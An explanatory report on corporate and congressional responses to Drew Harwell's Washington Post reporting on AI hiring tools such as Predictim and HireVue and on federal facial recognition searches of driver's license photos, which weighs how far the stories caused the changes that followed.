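# Corporate and policy responses to Drew Harwell's AI and surveillance reporting

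## Harwell's reporting and how to judge its effects

Drew Harwell is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence, surveillance and online media for The Washington Post. He joined the paper in 2014 from the Tampa Bay Times and wrote first about business, then about Donald Trump's companies and family. In December 2017 his editors assigned him to cover the effects of artificial intelligence and big data on American business and society. Roush (2017) reprinted their announcement in *Washington Post taps Harwell to cover AI and big data*. The editors expected him to write about companies' race for people's faces and voices, and about hidden biases in the algorithms that pick economic winners and losers.

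Harwell has since covered a wider range of subjects. Harwell and Ellison (2025), in *Inside the White House’s new media strategy to promote Trump as ‘KING’*, described how the administration had turned its press office into a rapid-response operation for social media. Poynter's *Drew Harwell*, an undated profile, lists him as a technology reporter at the Post, with honors from the Gerald Loeb Awards in 2024 and a share in a George Polk Award from 2021. It is less certain whether he still holds the job in late 2026, because the Post laid off staff that February, including Joseph Menn, a technology reporter who had covered hacking, surveillance and privacy (Roush, 2026, *Tech reporter Menn among the Washington Post layoffs*).

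The question of effects is sharpest for Harwell's stories from 2018 to 2021. In 2018 he wrote about Predictim, a start-up that used software to rate potential babysitters from their social media posts. In 2019 he described how HireVue, which sells video job interviews, scored applicants partly by facial analysis, which infers traits or emotions from a face. The same year he reported that federal agents were running facial recognition, which identifies a person by matching a face against stored images, on state driver's license photographs. In 2018 and 2019 he also wrote about deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show real people doing or saying things they did not. In 2020 he reported on searches of Maryland's license photographs by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and in 2021 on ICE's use of a commercial database built from utility customers'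 records.

Companies and lawmakers acted after these stories ran, but that sequence alone is weak evidence that the stories caused the actions. Suppose a newspaper reveals on Monday that a company's software does something unpleasant, and the company withdraws it on Friday. The company may have decided to withdraw it months earlier, or a large customer may have threatened to leave, or a regulator may have sent a letter. The reporter may even have taken up the subject because of an existing dispute, in which case the dispute explains both the story and the withdrawal.

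Selection bias also makes the effects of Harwell's reporting harder to judge, because people remember the exposés that came before a change and forget the rest. NDTV's index of his syndicated articles, *Drew Harwell The Washington Post*, includes a December 2019 story on colleges that used phone sensors and campus Wi-Fi to track students. An estimate of how often such reporting leads to change would have to count that story and all the others, whether or not change followed.

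### How investigative reporting leads to policy change

*Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1991) found that investigative reporters often collaborate with policymakers to set the agenda for reform, despite their image as adversaries, and that the public can be largely absent from the process. The book tested the traditional account, which scholars call the mobilization model, in which a newspaper exposes a wrong, the public becomes angry, and officials act because voters demand it. The research took a decade, followed six investigations from start to finish, and drew on interviews with more than 800 investigative journalists.

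One of the six investigations was a 1981 NBC broadcast about fraud in home health care. The researchers randomly assigned Chicago-area residents to watch either that program or a different one, and interviewed them before and after. The broadcast changed viewers' opinions, but the researchers saw no sign that angry viewers then pressed their representatives to act. The policy response came from cooperation between the journalists and Senate staff.

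This makes it harder to credit a story with a hearing or a bill. If officials were already working with the reporter or the reporter's sources, the article and the hearing may both have come from the same effort. The article could still have mattered by giving a legislator who already wanted a hearing a reason to hold it that month, but it can't have been the origin of the legislator's interest.

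Protess and his co-authors also distinguished several kinds of result, which the *Columbia Journalism Review* later discussed in an interview with the Stanford professor James T. Hamilton. Individualistic results affect particular people or firms, as when an official loses a job. Deliberative results are hearings, inquiries and commissions. Substantive results are changes in laws, rules or budgets. A story can lead to many hearings and inquiries without changing any law, rule or budget, so it helps to ask which kind of result someone means when they call a story influential.

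The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues ran a rare true experiment on the press, described in Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*. They recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, had groups of them publish on an agreed subject, and chose the publication dates at random. Over the following week, Twitter posts about the broad policy area rose by an amount equal to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This is good evidence that news coverage causes public discussion, because the random dates rule out the possibility that the outlets were just following existing interest. The experiment did not measure whether the discussion changed policy, and the findings of Protess and his co-authors are a reason to doubt that it usually does.

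Hamilton has gone furthest in quantifying the impact of investigative journalism. His book on its economics, *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), draws on more than 12,000 entries from 1979 to 2010 to the annual contest of Investigative Reporters and Editors, a US association of journalists. He treats a story as an investment and asks what society gets back, as he explained to Green-Barber in *How Much is Investigative Journalism Worth?* (2016). In his case studies, a dollar spent on a story could return hundreds of dollars in policy benefits.

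His best-known example comes from the Post. In Nieman Reports, a magazine about journalism, Hamilton recounted how a database specialist at the paper noticed that an FBI homicide report had no data on justifiable homicides by police. Reporters sought the missing data and found that police in Washington, D.C. shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. The five-part series, "Deadly Force," won a Pulitzer Prize in 1999, and the police department made major changes. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Hamilton counted eight lives saved, valued each at the $9 million that the federal government used, and arrived at a benefit of $72 million. The series cost about $400,000, so each dollar spent produced about $180 of benefit.

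The estimate depends on the figure of eight lives saved. Crediting the series with all eight assumes that nothing else would have made the police shoot fewer people. Yet Washington had appointed a new police chief in the spring of 1998, months before the series ran, and some of the improvement may be due to him. Hamilton's larger data set has a related weakness, because it relies on prize entries, for which journalists choose their proudest work and describe its results themselves. His figures probably show what successful investigations can be worth, rather than what a typical one achieves.

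### Sole cause, trigger and contribution

Much of the disagreement over whether a story "led to" a change comes from confusing three different claims. One is that the story was the *sole cause*, meaning that the change would never have happened without it and no other pressure was needed. News stories seldom meet this standard, because somebody with power has to care about what the story reveals and usually has other reasons to care.

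A *trigger* is a cause that explains why a response came when it did, even if other causes had made the response likely. For example, a company might drop a product two days after a damaging article appears. If the product had been losing customers for a year and the company faced a lawsuit over it, the company would probably have dropped it anyway, perhaps the following spring.

A story made a *contribution* to an outcome if the outcome had several causes and would have been less likely, smaller or slower without the story. This is the most modest of the claims and the easiest to support, but a contribution can be anything from decisive to minor, so anyone who claims one should say roughly how large it was.

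### Five questions to ask of each case

Since we can't observe what would have happened in 2019 without Harwell's stories, we can't test their effects by experiment, but we can ask the same questions about each case.

1. Who found the facts? If the reporter dug them out, then without the reporter there might have been nothing to respond to. If an advocacy group or a university researcher obtained them and handed them over, that group deserves part of the credit, and it might have found another newspaper. If the company had been advertising the practice on its own website, the story added attention and perhaps criticism, but no discovery.

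2. Did the response come after publication, or after the reporter's questions? Reporters ask for comment before they publish, so a company may act before any reader has seen a word. A change at that point is fairly strong evidence of the reporter's influence, because public anger can't have caused it. A change within days of publication suggests a trigger. A change fourteen months later leaves room for a great many other explanations.

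3. What reason did the actor give, and did it name the story? A company that names an article as its reason provides the most direct evidence there is. Its silence proves less. Few companies like to admit that a newspaper forced their hand, and most would sooner describe a retreat as a long-planned product decision.

4. What other pressures were at work? Lawsuits, regulators' inquiries, complaints, worried customers and earlier coverage all belong here. Dean Baquet, then executive editor of The New York Times, told CJR that journalists shouldn't aim for a particular impact, partly because it depends on things they don't control: the timing of the story, how people react, and whether other media take up the issue. Strong pressure from elsewhere makes it hard to call a story the sole cause. It doesn't rule out a trigger, especially if the pressure had been steady for a year and the change came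 in the week of publication.

5. How far did the change go, and did it last? A company can withdraw a product, or it can remove one feature that it no longer needed. A legislator can introduce a bill that never gets a vote. The answer reveals the size of the effect and nothing about its cause. A story may be entirely responsible for a trivial change.

Members of Congress often quote news stories in hearings or enter them into the hearing record, the official published transcript and the documents members attach to it. A citation shows that the member or the member's staff knew of the story, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because politicians and their aides look for material that supports positions they already hold. Better evidence of the story's effect would be a member who reversed a position and gave the story as the reason, or a bill with a provision aimed at something that only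 the story had revealed.

### When a newspaper reports on its own impact

Much of the evidence that Harwell's stories had effects comes from the Post, which has an interest in showing that they did. Visible results help a newspaper win prizes and persuade readers to pay for subscriptions. Some newsrooms also actively pursue results. CJR attributed the consequences of the Panama Papers, an offshore finance investigation that brought down a prime minister almost overnight, to a carefully planned campaign by the journalists' consortium behind it.

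The bias can occur without any false statements. A follow-up article can accurately report that a company changed its policy "after" or "following" the paper's investigation and leave readers to infer the cause. It may mention an earlier lawsuit only near the end, or not at all. A paper also has little reason to publish a follow-up when nothing happened.

Company statements, hearing records, senators' letters and coverage by rival outlets are better evidence of the reporting's effects than the Post's own accounts, because a newspaper tends to overstate its influence out of self-interest. These sources have slants too. A company has its own interest in understating the influence of the press, so its statement is good evidence of what it did and when, but weaker evidence of why. Accounts that go against the source's interest deserve extra weight, as when a company credits a story or a newspaper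 plays down its own part.

### A trial run: Digital Minds

A small Finnish case, unrelated to Harwell, shows how to apply the questions. Two psychologists founded Digital Minds in 2017. With a job applicant's consent, the company used off-the-shelf IBM software to scan the applicant's private emails and social media activity, including how quickly they replied to messages. It then produced a personality assessment for the employer. The service closed in 2019. This account comes from *Controversial service that ranked job seekers based on personal emails folds*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that took part in the events.

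At least two organizations found the facts. AlgorithmWatch included the company in a January 2019 report, and two AlgorithmWatch staff members then criticized the service in Politico. Finland's public broadcaster, YLE, revealed in May 2019 that fewer than ten job seekers had ever used the service.

The timing suggests that YLE's broadcast contributed more to the service's closure than the Politico article did. The company's co-founder, Juho Toivola, dismissed the Politico article as a "German take on the matter," and the service continued. It closed shortly after YLE's broadcast. Toivola's stated reason was that he was rethinking how to position the service in an ethically sound way, and AlgorithmWatch does not quote him crediting any story.

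The company also faced other strong pressures. One of the AlgorithmWatch writers had reported it to Finland's data protection ombudsman in late 2018, before any of this coverage appeared. The ombudsman, Reijo Aarnio, told YLE that he suspected a breach of the country's workplace privacy law, and he doubted that applicants who needed a job could freely refuse consent. With almost no customers and a regulator asking questions, the company had little reason to continue. The whole service ended, but this affected very few people, and Toivola did not rule out bringing it back in some other form.

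YLE's broadcast probably triggered the service's closure. AlgorithmWatch also contributed substantially, perhaps more through its complaint to the ombudsman than through its publications. Neither organization was the sole cause. AlgorithmWatch nonetheless wrote in its headline that the service folded "following AlgorithmWatch investigation," though it credited "AlgorithmWatch and others" in the sentence below.

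## Two hiring products withdrawn or changed: Predictim and HireVue

Predictim and HireVue both sold software that inferred job candidates' character for prospective employers. Predictim suspended its service within three weeks of Harwell's story about it. HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments about five months after his story about the company, and announced the change ten months later.

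### What Predictim sold

Sal Parsa and Joel Simonoff developed Predictim with $100,000 from SkyDeck, a start-up incubator at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Gizmodo's *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag ‘Risky’ Babysitters*, their first project had helped job seekers find and delete posts that might offend an employer. Predictim looked for the same kind of post for parents choosing a babysitter.

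A Predictim scan cost $24.99. The parent supplied the sitter's name and email address, and Predictim asked the sitter for broad access to their social media accounts. Sitters could refuse, but Predictim would tell the parent, and its email warned sitters that the parent couldn't hire them until they complied. The software analyzed years of text and images from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and rated the sitter from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest) for bullying, disrespect, explicit content and drug use.

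Harwell's *Wanted*, which the Post published on 23 November 2018, followed one Predictim scan from the perspectives of a mother and her babysitter. Jessie Battaglia, who lived near Los Angeles, had trusted her 24-year-old sitter, Malissa Nielsen, until Predictim gave Nielsen a 2 for bullying and disrespect, with no explanation. Nielsen thought she had agreed to let parents look at her posts, and Predictim never told her the results. Harwell also quoted researchers who said nobody had shown such ratings to be accurate. He reported that Sittercity, a large online marketplace for babysitters, planned to test them in early 2019.

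Predictim wanted publicity, and VentureBeat's *Babysitter screening app Predictim uses AI to sniff out bullies* had described the ratings and the price when the service launched that October. Staff at Facebook or Twitter could therefore have learned what Predictim did a month before Harwell's story. His contribution was to find a sitter whom the software had marked down and to ask experts whether it worked.

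### From publication to the pause

Facebook acted first, apparently before the story ran. In the week after publication, its spokeswoman, Katy Dormer, said the company had sharply limited Predictim's access to Facebook and Instagram data "a few weeks ago," according to Harwell's follow-up article, which the Daily Herald ran as *Facebook, Twitter crack down on AI babysitter-rating service*. Facebook banned developers from using personal data to judge people for hiring or eligibility. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook and Twitter take action on AI babysitter app* (2018), dated 27 November, also says Facebook limited Predictim's access "earlier this month."

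The Post's story appeared on Friday, 23 November, and reached the front page that weekend. By Saturday, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson had called the product "downright evil" on Twitter. The security company Sophos reproduced his post on its news site.

On Monday, 26 November, Predictim received a letter from Twitter, which had investigated the company and cut off its access to Twitter's application programming interfaces (APIs). APIs let outside software draw on a platform's data. That same week, Facebook opened an inquiry into scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages without using an API. BBC News first reported the crackdown. On Tuesday, 27 November, Predictim's founders told the Post that they would carry on with publicly available data.

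Predictim received more bad publicity from an article by Brian Merchant, a Gizmodo reporter who had run scans on people he trusted. Aldrich (2018) shared the article on a personal blog on 6 December. Merchant's babysitter, a Black woman, scored a 3 for disrespect because of some harmless jokes. A white friend who wrote vulgar comedy for a living scored better. Parsa told Merchant that Predictim no longer asked sitters for permission because parents had felt awkward about it. A few days into the test, a warning appeared on the site that customers must not use the results for employment decisions, even though the service existed to help people choose babysitters.

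Harwell reported on 14 December, in *AI start-up that screens babysitters halts launch, citing heavy backlash*, that Predictim had paused its launch indefinitely. The company would run no new scans and offered refunds.

### How much of this the story caused

Harwell's questions could conceivably have led Facebook to look into Predictim and take its first step, if he contacted the company about a week before the Post published his story. Privacy International's *Predictim offers US parents risk analysis of babysitters* links to the story at a web address containing the date 16 November, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Post was already preparing it then.

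The other evidence suggests that Harwell's inquiry didn't prompt Facebook to restrict Predictim. His story includes no comment from Facebook about Predictim and doesn't mention the restriction. If his inquiry had just led to it, he would have had every reason to say so. He didn't claim credit in the follow-up either, though doing so would have flattered his newspaper. Publicity from the October launch or a routine review could explain Facebook's decision equally well. Predictim's founders said only that they had spoken with Facebook policy officials "in recent weeks," and neither side gave an exact date or said what had drawn Facebook's attention. Gizmodo later wrote that both platforms had responded to "the media storm," but that is probably wrong about Facebook's first restriction.

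The case is much stronger for Twitter. Its spokesman, Nick Pacilio, said in CBS News' *AI babysitting service Predictim vows to stay online* that Twitter investigated when it "became aware" of the service. He didn't say how it became aware, but Twitter's letter arrived on the first Monday after a widely shared story, which very likely triggered the decision. Facebook's scraping inquiry had a more immediate cause. According to Sophos's account of the BBC report, Facebook opened it after Predictim said it was still scraping public data. Parsa denied to CBS that Predictim used automated scrapers on Facebook.

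Parsa told the BBC that everyone looks people up online and that Predictim merely automated the process. Speaking to the Post, he guessed that Facebook and Twitter, which profit from the same data, had "ganged up on us" because they gained nothing from his product. Dormer replied that Facebook was only protecting people's data. Parsa's theory can't explain the timing, because Twitter had the same commercial interest in October, when it left Predictim alone.

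The restrictions' contribution to the pause is harder to judge. Parsa said they wouldn't reduce the ratings' accuracy, and Simonoff told Gizmodo that Predictim hadn't been using either platform's API, but the founders had an obvious reason to play down the loss of their best sources of data. If they were right, the main damage was to the company's reputation. Sittercity, for example, said it would consider the news while vetting the service.

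Harwell wrote that Predictim paused "citing heavy backlash following a Washington Post report," but the parts of the notice that he and Gizmodo Australia quoted don't mention the Post. In those parts, the founders wrote that feedback had "overwhelmed" them, called some of it "very helpful" and promised to return.

Better evidence comes from people with no stake in the Post's reputation. Gizmodo, a competitor, reported that the Post's article had gone viral, and Parsa complained to Gizmodo that the media had treated Predictim unfairly. The article therefore probably triggered the pause, while the platforms and Gizmodo contributed to it. The whole service stopped, but it had only about 1,000 active users by Parsa's count.

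### How HireVue scored faces

Harwell briefly mentioned HireVue in his Predictim story, in a passage on software that analyzed applicants' tone, words and facial movements. The company was still scoring faces eleven months later, when he made it the subject of *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). Currier (2019) listed the story under 22 October on an ethics blog.

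HireVue, based in Utah, sold video interviewing software to more than 700 companies. In 2014 it added an automated assessment, which more than 100 employers had used on over a million applicants by the time of the story. To build an assessment for a job, HireVue had the employer's current staff in that job take the interview, from the best performers to the worst. It matched their recorded responses to their work records, such as how well they had met sales quotas. The software then scored applicants by how closely they resembled the staff who had done well in the job.

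A typical interview lasted 30 minutes, had about six questions and yielded up to 500,000 data points. Some of these described small facial movements, which the software used to estimate traits such as how an applicant would behave around angry customers. Nathan Mondragon, HireVue's chief industrial-organizational psychologist, told Harwell that facial movements could make up 29% of a score, with words and voice making up the rest. HireVue sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers for employers and never showed applicants their scores.

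Harwell quoted experts who disputed the science behind HireVue's product. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a neuroscientist who had led a review of more than 1,000 papers on facial expression and emotion, said software had become good at detecting a frown but remained poor at interpreting it, since people also scowl when they concentrate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research center, called the product "pseudoscience." Loren Larsen, HireVue's chief technology officer, answered that human recruiters already reject people for their shoes, and that algorithms remove most of that prejudice. HireVue declined to open the system to an independent audit, although Larsen said the company was exploring one.

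HireVue's executives supplied most of the technical facts in the story, including the 29% figure. As with Predictim, Harwell also included people who had been assessed, in this case about a dozen job applicants, and put the company's claims to scientists qualified to judge them.

### EPIC's complaint

On 6 November 2019, fifteen days after the story, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC (2019) announced the complaint the same day.

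EPIC accused HireVue of deception for telling applicants that it did not use facial recognition. The statement was true in the usual sense of the term, because the software didn't try to identify anyone. But in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), EPIC argued that the FTC had used the term more broadly, to include technology that analyzes a face to predict expression or emotion, which would make HireVue's statement false.

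EPIC also called the secret scoring unfair because applicants couldn't understand, challenge or reasonably avoid it. It cited AI principles that the United States had endorsed through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It wanted the FTC to halt the scoring and make the algorithms public, as Harwell reported in *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019).

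The complaint's substance seems to have depended little on the Post. EPIC based its legal claims on HireVue's own statements and the FTC's past positions, without naming the newspaper. EPIC's case page, *In re HireVue*, attributes to HireVue a range of 10% to 30% for the share of a score based on the face, while Harwell reported 29%. The page also lists six articles about HireVue, including pieces in the Financial Times and The Guardian. The earliest is the Post's story.

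Harwell's story may have prompted EPIC to file its complaint, or to file it that month. The fifteen days between them were enough time to write one, particularly for a group that had filed a complaint over Facebook's use of facial recognition the year before. But Harwell didn't suggest that his story had led to the filing when he mentioned it in his article on the complaint, and EPIC hasn't credited the story either.

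### Why HireVue dropped facial analysis

HireVue announced the change on 12 January 2021, almost fifteen months after the story. But the company had made the decision in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for human resources managers. That was about four months after EPIC's complaint, so the story and the complaint are more likely to have influenced the decision than the announcement date suggests.

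The company gave one reason in its announcement and another in interviews. HireVue (2021) said in the press release that it had "proactively removed" visual analysis from new assessments because it added little now that language software had improved. The release does not mention EPIC, the Post or any critic. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, gave the same explanation in *Industry leadership*.

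HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, was more candid with reporters. In Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), he said facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern." He told SHRM much the same and said the public concern was about "everything related to AI."

HireVue's figures support the first reason. Lindsey Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and only 4% in jobs with a lot of customer contact (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021).

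These numbers can be consistent with the 29% that Mondragon gave Harwell because they measure something different. If a weather station averages two thermometers hanging side by side, each supplies half of the reading, but removing one hardly affects the accuracy because the other measures the same air. Similarly, facial movements could make up a large part of a score while adding little information beyond the applicant's words. Zuloaga told SHRM that what people say and what their faces do often align closely.

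HireVue supplied all of these figures, the first while selling the feature and the others while abandoning it. If they are right, the company had let as much as 29% of some applicants' scores depend on information that was nearly useless for most jobs. That partly vindicates the scientists in Harwell's story, who had said that a person's face was a poor guide to what they were like.

The two reasons explain the decision best together. By Parker's account, the feature added a little accuracy, which would have been reason enough to keep it if it hadn't caused public concern. Parker's remark also deserves more weight than the press release because it was an admission against the company's interest. Even the research behind the decision, which Zuloaga dated to early 2020, came after the story and the complaint. HireVue may have been checking its models routinely, or it may have wanted to know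 whether a controversial feature was worth defending.

Many people besides Harwell had created that concern. The governor of Illinois signed the state's video interview law in August 2019, two months before Harwell's story. From 1 January 2020, the law required employers to tell applicants how AI would assess their interviews and to get their consent. It didn't ban facial analysis, and HireVue said it supported the law, but employers now had to explain a practice that many applicants found creepy. HireVue was also getting a new majority owner, the private equity firm Carlyle Group. Carlyle might well have wanted fewer controversies, though there is no direct evidence that it influenced the decision.

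EPIC (2021) headlined its own account "HireVue, Facing FTC Complaint From EPIC, Halts Use of Facial Recognition," which suggests that the complaint led to the change. EPIC, like a newspaper, has an interest in showing that its work gets results. Kahn, who had no such interest, wrote that the company acted partly in response to criticism, and he cited the complaint as an example. The Post's story probably made a modest contribution by bringing the scientists' objections and the applicants' complaints to a large audience. EPIC's complaint, which carried a risk of federal action, probably mattered at least as much.

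### What HireVue kept, and the dispute over its audit

HireVue removed facial analysis only from new assessments. According to a critical article that Low (2021) reposted, some older models would continue to use facial characteristics at least into 2021.

HireVue also kept analyzing speech. Zuloaga told SHRM that tone and pauses were small factors and that the company was reviewing them for bias. Parker said the software mainly assessed the content of transcribed answers. EPIC objected that analyzing speech and intonation raised similar risks of discrimination. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that neither intonation nor word choice had a credible causal link to success at work.

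HireVue had announced the change together with the results of an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The auditors concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." They had examined only one use, hiring people early in their careers, and told SHRM that their review was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. They also found that minority applicants were more likely to give very short answers, which the software struggled to score, and advised HireVue to check for bias against different accents.

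The article that Low reposted accused HireVue of mischaracterizing the audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to ask whether such audits reduce bias or are just good publicity. The audit is weak evidence about why facial analysis ended, since HireVue described the two decisions as independent. HireVue later hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, for a bias audit and publicized it (HireVue, 2023).

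The FTC declined to comment when EPIC filed its complaint. As of August 2026, EPIC's case page listed no investigation, order or settlement. If the complaint influenced HireVue, it did so through bad publicity or fear of an inquiry, not through any known FTC action.

### Three weeks against five months

Harwell's influence is easier to see at Predictim, mainly because Twitter acted the Monday after his story ran, which left little time for anything else to prompt the decision. HireVue had faced a new state law, a federal complaint, hostile scientists and much other press coverage by the time it made its decision, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

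The response was also fast because Predictim was a month-old start-up that relied on data from larger companies, which already prohibited what it was doing. Twitter could enforce its rule in a day and lose nothing. No outside company could shut down HireVue's product in the same way, and HireVue had hundreds of paying customers. Some of them, such as Hilton and Unilever, praised the product to Harwell in the same story that criticized it.

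Harwell's Predictim story had a clearer effect than his HireVue story, but a smaller one. Predictim's pause protected the babysitters of perhaps a thousand customers. HireVue handled more than six million video interviews in 2020, though only about a fifth of its customers used the automated scoring. Even a modest share of the credit for ending facial analysis at HireVue could therefore represent a larger effect than most of the credit for stopping Predictim.

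## How Congress used the facial recognition and deepfake stories

Members of Congress openly used Harwell's facial recognition reporting. In July 2019, one committee chairman put two of his articles into a hearing record, and another committee asked ICE for a briefing on a practice Harwell had just described. But Congress passed no law limiting the practice, and there is little sign that it used his deepfake stories.

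### Searches of driver's license photographs

On 7 July, Harwell (2019) reported in *FBI, ICE use driver’s license photos without owners’ knowledge or consent* that federal agents had been running facial recognition on state driver's license photographs for years. Unlike police databases of fingerprints and DNA, which come from criminal suspects, license databases hold pictures of most of a state's residents, most of whom have never been charged with a crime.

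A search could involve very little paperwork. A federal agent emailed a photograph to an official at the state's motor vehicle department, who ran it against the license photos and replied with details of any possible matches. Some agents had a subpoena or a court order, but many sent only the email. They looked for witnesses and victims as well as suspects, and some of the suspected crimes were as minor as petty theft. In Vermont, a local police officer asked for help identifying a thief caught on video, and a state official forwarded the request to a colleague with the question, "Can we play NCIS for this officer?" Utah's log listed nearly 2,000 searches for outside agencies between 2015 and 2017, about half of them for federal agents.

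Utah, Vermont and Washington let undocumented immigrants drive legally with licenses or special permits. Immigrants had given these states their photographs to follow the law, and ICE was now searching those photographs. Clare Garvie, who led the research behind the story, called this "an insane breach of trust."

Garvie and her colleagues at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology found the records, and the center gave them to Harwell. The researchers had sent public records requests to every state in July 2017, according to Fortune (2019). Many states ignored or denied the requests, and only three provided useful documents. The New York Times ran its own story by Catie Edmondson on the same day as Harwell's, according to Georgetown Law's *Center on Privacy & Technology* (2019). Edmondson acknowledged that the Post had been first, but the public would probably have learned of ICE's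 searches that day even if Harwell had never written about them.

The FBI's use of license photos was already public. At a 4 June hearing, published in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), FBI official Kimberly Del Greco had answered questions about the bureau's searches. IAPP's *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI* reported her testimony that agents needed an open assessment or an active investigation to run a search. FCW's *Are federal facial recognition programs supported by existing law?* (2019) reported that she cited the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which lets states disclose license photos, as legal authority.

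The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had also released the figures Harwell used for the scale of the FBI's program that month. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia let federal agencies such as the FBI scan their license photos, and the FBI had logged more than 390,000 facial recognition searches of various databases since 2011. The new information on 7 July was mainly about ICE and how casually agents and state officials arranged the searches.

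### Cummings, Jordan and the Judiciary Committee

Elijah Cummings, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the Oversight Committee, told the Post that the searches were "often done in the shadows with no consent." Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, sounds at least as angry in Harwell's story, but he made his remarks at the June hearing, a month before publication.

Jordan made the same argument to NPR on 9 July, in an interview WUSF carried as *Lawmakers Concerned By Agents Use Of Driver's Licenses To Track Migrants*. He said that in almost every state that had given the FBI access, an unelected official had signed an agreement and the legislature had never voted. He also said he was working with Cummings's staff on a bill. The interviewer introduced him as having raised concerns before the new documents came out, so the story gave him a larger audience for a view he already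 held.

The Judiciary Committee's response is better evidence that the reporting had an effect. Harwell's follow-up in the Washington Post on 9 July 2019, *Facial-recognition use by federal agencies draws lawmakers' anger*, reported that the committee had asked ICE for a briefing on its use of state license databases and planned to ask the FBI for one too. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers call for new restrictions on U.S. federal agency access* repeated other reactions the Post had collected. Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, said it was "safe to assume" that Congress would act soon. Zoe Lofgren, also a California Democrat, called the searches an unwarranted intrusion that no law had authorized.

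The disclosures of 7 July very likely triggered the Judiciary Committee's request, because a spokeswoman announced it within two days and it concerned ICE's previously unknown license searches. But the Times article or the Georgetown documents alone could have prompted the same request, so Harwell deserves only part of the credit.

### The Homeland Security hearing

The House Homeland Security Committee held its hearing on 10 July, three days after the story, but had planned it well before. Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat who chaired the committee, had said a month earlier that he planned to hold hearings in July on the Department of Homeland Security's use of biometrics, which identifies people by physical traits such as faces and fingerprints. The committee also held roundtables in June with industry and privacy groups. Harwell's story mentioned the coming hearing.

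The hearing may instead help explain the date of the story. The Georgetown center was one of more than 30 groups that signed a letter asking Congress to suspend the department's use of facial recognition, and Thompson entered the letter in the record. The center wanted Congress to act, so it had an obvious reason to release its findings in the week of the hearing, though there is no direct evidence that it chose the date for that reason.

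Thompson also entered two of Harwell's articles into the record, the license story and a June report on stolen border photos. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *About Face* (2020) reprints both in full. The advocates' letter cited three of Harwell's stories, including an October 2018 story about a meeting between Amazon and ICE on facial recognition. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already submitted that story to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform at a hearing on 22 May, before the license story was published.

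In his opening statement, Thompson came close to Harwell's wording when he said "recent reports" indicated that ICE had been scanning millions of license photos without people's knowledge or consent. Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, entered the Times article in the record, then read Harwell's first sentence almost word for word. She attributed it to "the article" and did not name Harwell or the Post.

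She also said that agents had scanned "hundreds of millions" of photos. That figure appeared in an early version of Harwell's story, which other newspapers reprinted, but the version Thompson entered has only "millions." Jackson Lee or her staff had evidently worked from the early text, so the official transcript includes the larger number, which the Post had already dropped.

Only two of the seventeen members who questioned the witnesses raised the license searches. Xochitl Torres Small, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether the witnesses' agencies were accessing state license databases and whether the states required warrants. John Wagner of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) replied that its facial recognition program for travelers didn't use license data. He said CBP did retrieve photos from about five states whose licenses can replace a passport at the border, and had access to other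 drivers' biographical data for law enforcement. He did not answer the question about warrants. When Jackson Lee asked how the agencies protected due process and gave people notice, Wagner defended the accuracy of face matching at airports.

These answers missed the point of the story partly because the agencies that had run the searches, ICE and the FBI, were absent. The FBI is part of the Justice Department. ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security, but PBS's *Facial recognition technology, privacy under scrutiny at House committee hearing* (2019) noted that morning that nobody from ICE was expected to testify. The witnesses came from CBP, the Transportation Security Administration, the Secret Service and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition software. The committee surely did not build the hearing around Harwell's story, or it would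 have called ICE first.

The story also did not persuade the committee's senior Republican, Mike Rogers of Alabama. He said that nobody had a "reasonable expectation of privacy in a Government ID photo," and that police had long identified suspects by looking through books of photographs. On this view, the software only speeds up a familiar task. Jordan, also a Republican, thought that searching millions of drivers' faces was a new power that needed a legislature's consent.

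Another Republican, Clay Higgins of Louisiana, unintentionally helped Jordan's side. He entered into the record an opinion article by James O'Neill, New York City's police commissioner, to support police use of the technology. O'Neill had reassured readers that his department compared faces only with arrest photos, not pictures from the motor vehicle department.

### The stolen border photos

Harwell and his colleague Geoffrey Fowler had reported on 10 June that hackers had stolen photos of travelers and license plates from a CBP subcontractor. CBP said the theft affected fewer than 100,000 people, photographed in vehicles at a single land crossing over a month and a half. It wouldn't name the subcontractor, but the title of the Word file containing its statement to the Post included "Perceptics", the name of a Tennessee company that makes license plate readers.

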